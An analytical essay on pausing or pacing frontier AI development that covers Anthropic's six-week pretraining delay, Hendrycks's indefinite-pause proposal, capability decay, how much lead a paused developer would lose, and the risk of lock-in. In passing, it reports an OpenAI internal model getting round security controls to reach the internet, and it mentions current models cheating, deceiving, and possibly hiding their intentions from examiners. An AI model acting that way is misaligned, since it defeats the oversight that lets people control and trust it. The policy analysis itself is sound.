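In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible law but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Yet the law he wants would sometimes stop training. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. By Herzog and Parson's definition, that is a moratorium with a condition for ending it, so pacing and pausing overlap more than Amodei's wording suggests.

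Anthropic has also delayed one of its own training runs. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an essay passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers only that model's pretraining, not the rest of the company's research. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work is not far enough along by January.

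In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed training without any such incident. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Amodei would like a longer, industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

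Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to prefer narrower technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

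### Which parts of the capability would decay

A frontier developer needs trained weights, code, data, chips, staff and suppliers. The table estimates how a pause like the one Hendrycks describes would affect each. The estimates are based on the earlier cases because no frontier developer has yet stopped for long enough for anyone to measure the effects.

| Part | Use during the pause | Likely loss |
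|---|---|---|
| Weights | Serve customers and safety researchers | None, though rivals' models may overtake them within months |
| Code | Runs smaller experiments | Slow, if engineers keep adapting it to new chips |
| Training data | Stays in storage | Slow, as the material becomes dated |
| Chips | Serve customers and run experiments | Gradual over several years, as newer chips do the same work more cheaply |
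| Staff | Move to permitted research | Small if they stay, fast if they leave |
| Suppliers | Build for other buyers | Small at first, larger if orders fall |

Most of what an AI developer would need to resume work after a pause is stored in files. It could keep complete copies of its weights, code, data and experimental results at very little cost and reload them years later, whereas nuclear weapons plants had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in warheads. The developer would still need chips that could run the old code and people who understood why earlier runs had failed.

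A six-week pause is too short to matter for skill. Under the assumptions used earlier for a year-long halt, staff will keep about 98% of their experience, and their costs will be about half a percent higher at the restart.

Reassigned staff may be away for much longer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, later training and running finished models. It was moving more than 100 others. They will still study the same models with the same tools, so they should lose skill slowly. A team that has lost its most experienced members could have more trouble, as the ambulance companies in Mississippi did.

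Investors have not pulled out either. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the company announced the six-week delay. A single day's price is weak evidence, particularly as unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious setback.

Capability would be harder to preserve during an indefinite halt. Many investors are paying for data centres because they expect better models, and if they stopped, suppliers would cut production and staff would look for other careers. Hendrycks's exception for existing models would reduce these losses, since those models would continue to bring in revenue and keep the chips in use.

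### How much of the skill the models hold

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of the knowledge behind frontier training is tacit. The available evidence suggests that a smaller share of it is tacit than in weapons design, but that the tacit part matters.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A written report could not give away much of the kind of know-how that weapons designers describe, so Anthropic evidently believes that some of its most valuable knowledge can be written down, though it may have been overcautious.

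Rivals have also caught up quickly without the leaders' private papers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long each major open-weight model, which anyone can download, took to match the score of an earlier closed model. Several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. The countries that followed the United States to the atomic bomb took four to nine years. This comparison makes AI developers look better at catching up than they are, because they can study a rival's model by using it, and a similar score does not prove similar skill.

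Part of the skill may now be in the models themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those who had Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model evidently contributed something that the others had to work out for themselves. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, so it may be weak evidence about open-ended research.

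Judgement has proved harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. The answer was "not yet", according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. People therefore still supply much of the judgement about what is worth trying, which is also what designers at Los Alamos and Livermore found hardest to write down.

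Even so, the models' share is probably large and growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

A developer could store the AI systems that contribute to its research and switch them on again after a pause, whereas a retired weapons designer takes their judgement with them. The danger is a pause that also barred AI from AI research, because staff would then have to do by hand the work they had been delegating, and some might be out of practice.

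### What a lone pause costs the leader

For a fast-moving field, missed progress matters more than forgotten skill. METR tracks progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *m* months it therefore grows by a factor of

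2^(*m*/3.6)

Six weeks is worth a factor of about 1.3, and a year is worth a factor of about 10.

Suppose a leader's best model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, and the leader stops improving it while everyone else continues. The table uses Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 for the followers' lags. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed model, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

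| Length of pause | Leader, if it had not paused | Leader, after pausing | Follower 93 days behind | Follower 177 days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 24 hours | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| Six weeks | 31 hours | 24 hours | 17 hours | 10 hours |
| 93 days | 43 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| Six months | 76 hours | 24 hours | 42 hours | 25 hours |
| One year | 241 hours | 24 hours | 134 hours | 79 hours |

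A six-week pause leaves the leader 51 days ahead of the closer follower. A 93-day pause eliminates the lead, and a one-year pause leaves the former leader about nine months behind.

The example treats all the closed developers as one leader. A single company has a much smaller lead, because it also competes with other closed developers. Mantell and Stewart report that in October models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index. If either company had stopped completely for six weeks, it would have fallen six weeks behind the other. The table's figures therefore apply better to a joint pause by the closed developers than to Anthropic's delay, which has not stopped the company's other research.

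The lag depends on what one measures and when. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model replaced it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an overall gap of about 4.4 months from METR's task lengths. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which would allow a longer pause than Raschka's figures do. Raschka counted only public models, so the companies' true lead may be longer than 93 days.

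The doubling time is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. A 10% change would put a year's progress at between 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths were less certain, by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected every model equally would not change the number of days between models.

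The most doubtful assumption is that followers would keep their pace after catching up. Following is easier than leading because a follower knows what is possible and can learn from the leader's models. Once followers had caught up with the paused leader, they would have to find the next advances themselves. They would probably take the lead later than the table shows, although nobody can say by how much.

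### Chip limits as an imposed slowdown

Since 2022 the United States has been deliberately slowing some of these followers by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions work like an involuntary partial halt, limiting the affected laboratories' access to chips but leaving them their staff, code and data.

Chinese laboratories have not lost the ability to train strong models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Limits on chip exports to China may have put them further behind, but nobody can observe how far they would have got without the limits. Enforcement is also incomplete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The same newsletter reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so tighter limits could still hurt Chinese laboratories.

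Amodei wants to keep the chip limits while American companies slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills on chip controls. Each month that the limits add to China's lag is another month that American developers could pause without losing their lead. But the limits also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and they could make it less willing to join an agreement. If China did develop competitive chips, the United States would lose its main means of slowing China.

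### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, so permanent loss is much less likely for AI than for earlier technologies such as supersonic airliners and reactors, which could not be preserved this way. Copying also limits what a halt can achieve, because a government that closes a laboratory cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A thief could also carry unreleased weights out of a country that had paused.

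AI also has far more funding. Boom Supersonic had raised roughly $700 million by the time its demonstrator flew, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Most of the cancelled programmes ended because customers or governments no longer wanted to pay for them. A pause on frontier AI would interrupt development of products that customers still want, so developers would have good reason to resume it.

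Only a few companies train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers of the best chips. A government would therefore have fewer organisations to watch than in stem cell research, where any well-equipped biology laboratory could take part. But the number of developers grows quickly further from the frontier, and those following the leaders are only months behind.

The speed of progress makes the largest difference. The lag at a restart is *gT* + *f*, where *gT* is the progress missed and *f* is the skill lost. Supersonic airliners missed little progress because hardly anyone was trying to build one, but the original teams disappeared. For AI, the missed progress would be the larger part. In a year-long pause that let staff keep working on smaller models, forgetting would raise costs by about 4% on the earlier assumptions, while the field would miss a tenfold increase in task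 length.

### Futility and the lost lead

Critics often object that a pause is futile because others will continue. This is true only if other laboratories already have the skills, as those in Israel, Singapore and Britain did when the United States limited stem cell funding, and can replace most of the work that stopped.

Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated several of AI Impacts' cases of resisted technologies, gives the best reply. He argues that most innovation in a field comes from one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the work usually does not reappear elsewhere. Other countries find it much easier to copy an existing technology than to invent the next one. In one of his examples, Russia and China approved their Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the West's stronger medical research.

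Heninger's argument is persuasive for a pause that covers all the leading companies, since most of them are American and one government could bind them. It is weaker for a pause by one company, because its nearest rivals can advance without copying it. Developers of open-weight models fall in between, because they have repeatedly caught up but have not yet led.

Companies could also end a voluntary pause as soon as it became expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that banks accept government supervisors in their offices only because the law requires it, and he expects evaluators invited in by AI companies to lose their independence. The bird flu researchers decided for themselves when their pause had achieved enough. But a voluntary pause by one company can still be useful if its goal doesn't depend on what other companies do. Anthropic, for example, can protect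 its own weights better whether or not OpenAI does the same.

Two past cases give only limited support to the related objection that a country that pauses will lose its lead for good. Britain and France led the world in supersonic airliners and then lost the ability to build them, but no rival overtook them. In stem cell research, where rivals did continue, American output had nearly returned to its predicted level by 2007, six years after the funding limit began.

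A paused AI developer would keep its chips and could learn from the developers that had passed it. If it could follow them as closely as Kimi K3.1 Pro follows the closed models, it would soon be about three months behind instead of nine. A coordinated slowdown would avoid even that lag, because developers would stay in roughly the same position relative to each other.

This reply assumes the leader stays a fixed amount of time ahead. If AI does a growing share of the research, the company in front may improve faster because it is in front, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the length of the tasks its AI could complete doubled every 1.8 months, while a follower's doubled every 3.6. The ratio between them would grow tenfold in a year, and there is no precedent in past technologies for how a follower would recover. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's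 findings make runaway acceleration more likely but still far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing for experiments could slow it down. People who expect runaway acceleration have the strongest reason both to fear losing a lead and to want everyone to slow down.

### Whether a pause would end

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

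Barnett's argument depends on temporary halts fairly often becoming lasting. He divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and those that turned into indefinite bans, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. The US government has since prohibited funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function work, which strengthens his case. But the 1958 nuclear test moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty he cites as the lasting ban.

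Lock-in could be more likely for AI because a capable model could hide its intentions from its examiners. If the law required developers to prove that a model was safe, they might never be able to. Barnett also thought that an overhang could prolong a pause, because governments that feared a jump in capability would keep putting off the restart.

He expected a long ban to require something close to a world government. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model costs less to train, so inspectors have to watch more and more people. He put the price of 10^24 operations at about $1 million in 2023. After two years, the limit that would hold capabilities constant is 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost less than $3 million at that price.

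Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made a similar objection to Hendrycks on a panel they shared, saying that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Heninger disagreed with Barnett about enforcement. He argued that ordinary regulation can stifle a single industry for decades while the rest of society changes little. His example was American nuclear power, where regulation made new plants uneconomical without a police state or an economic collapse. A few companies dominate several stages of the AI supply chain, and governments already control many physical goods. He also expected algorithms to improve much more slowly in a long pause, because money and talented people would leave for other fields.

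Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent, because both regulation and slow growth in electricity demand hurt it. Nobody can build a reactor unnoticed, but a small AI training run looks much like any other computing. Heninger conceded that researchers can do AI work remotely and send the results anywhere as software. He also acknowledged that most of his evidence concerned pauses of about fifty years, and that he had much less evidence about pauses of a thousand years.

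The disagreement depends on how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. If they kept improving at their present pace, inspectors would soon face the problem Barnett and Hodak describe. If progress slowed as sharply as Heninger expects, controls on large data centres might be enough for decades. A pause of a year or two would need much less surveillance on either view.

An expiry date and a funded review body would reduce the risk of lock-in, but Hendrycks's proposal is indefinite. Anthropic's delay has a target date, but the company can push that date back.

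### The jump afterwards and the time gained

Some critics instead fear that progress would resume with a dangerous jump after a pause. This fear has little historical support. AI Impacts found only one partial example, though few of the technologies it examined had inputs that improved as fast as AI's.

The jump would also be smaller if algorithmic progress slowed without larger training runs, although Davidson notes that METR did not expect such a bottleneck. Governments could also make a jump less likely by letting the size of runs rise in small steps after a pause, so evaluators could test each new level before developers went further. They would have to enforce those steps when companies were most eager to catch up.

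Supporters of a slowdown want delay, and they assume history shows that people use the time well. The recombinant DNA organisers did, agreeing on safety rules within seven months. But the American bodies meant to review embryo research lost their budgets or had their advice refused, and that halt achieved little of what its designers intended.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a waste of time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

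His comparison raises a problem for his own plan. If the models of 2023 revealed little about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may reveal little about their successors, and safety researchers could spend a pause solving problems that the next generation does not have. Slowing down would help with this more than stopping, because researchers would still see new models but have longer to study each one. A stop would be better for work that does not depend on the next model, such as protecting model weights and patching critical infrastructure, and Hendrycks would have companies spend part of the pause on this work.

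Mowshowitz doubts that moderate caution is enough. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices by developers can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a six-week delay could make Anthropic's next model somewhat safer without reducing the larger danger.
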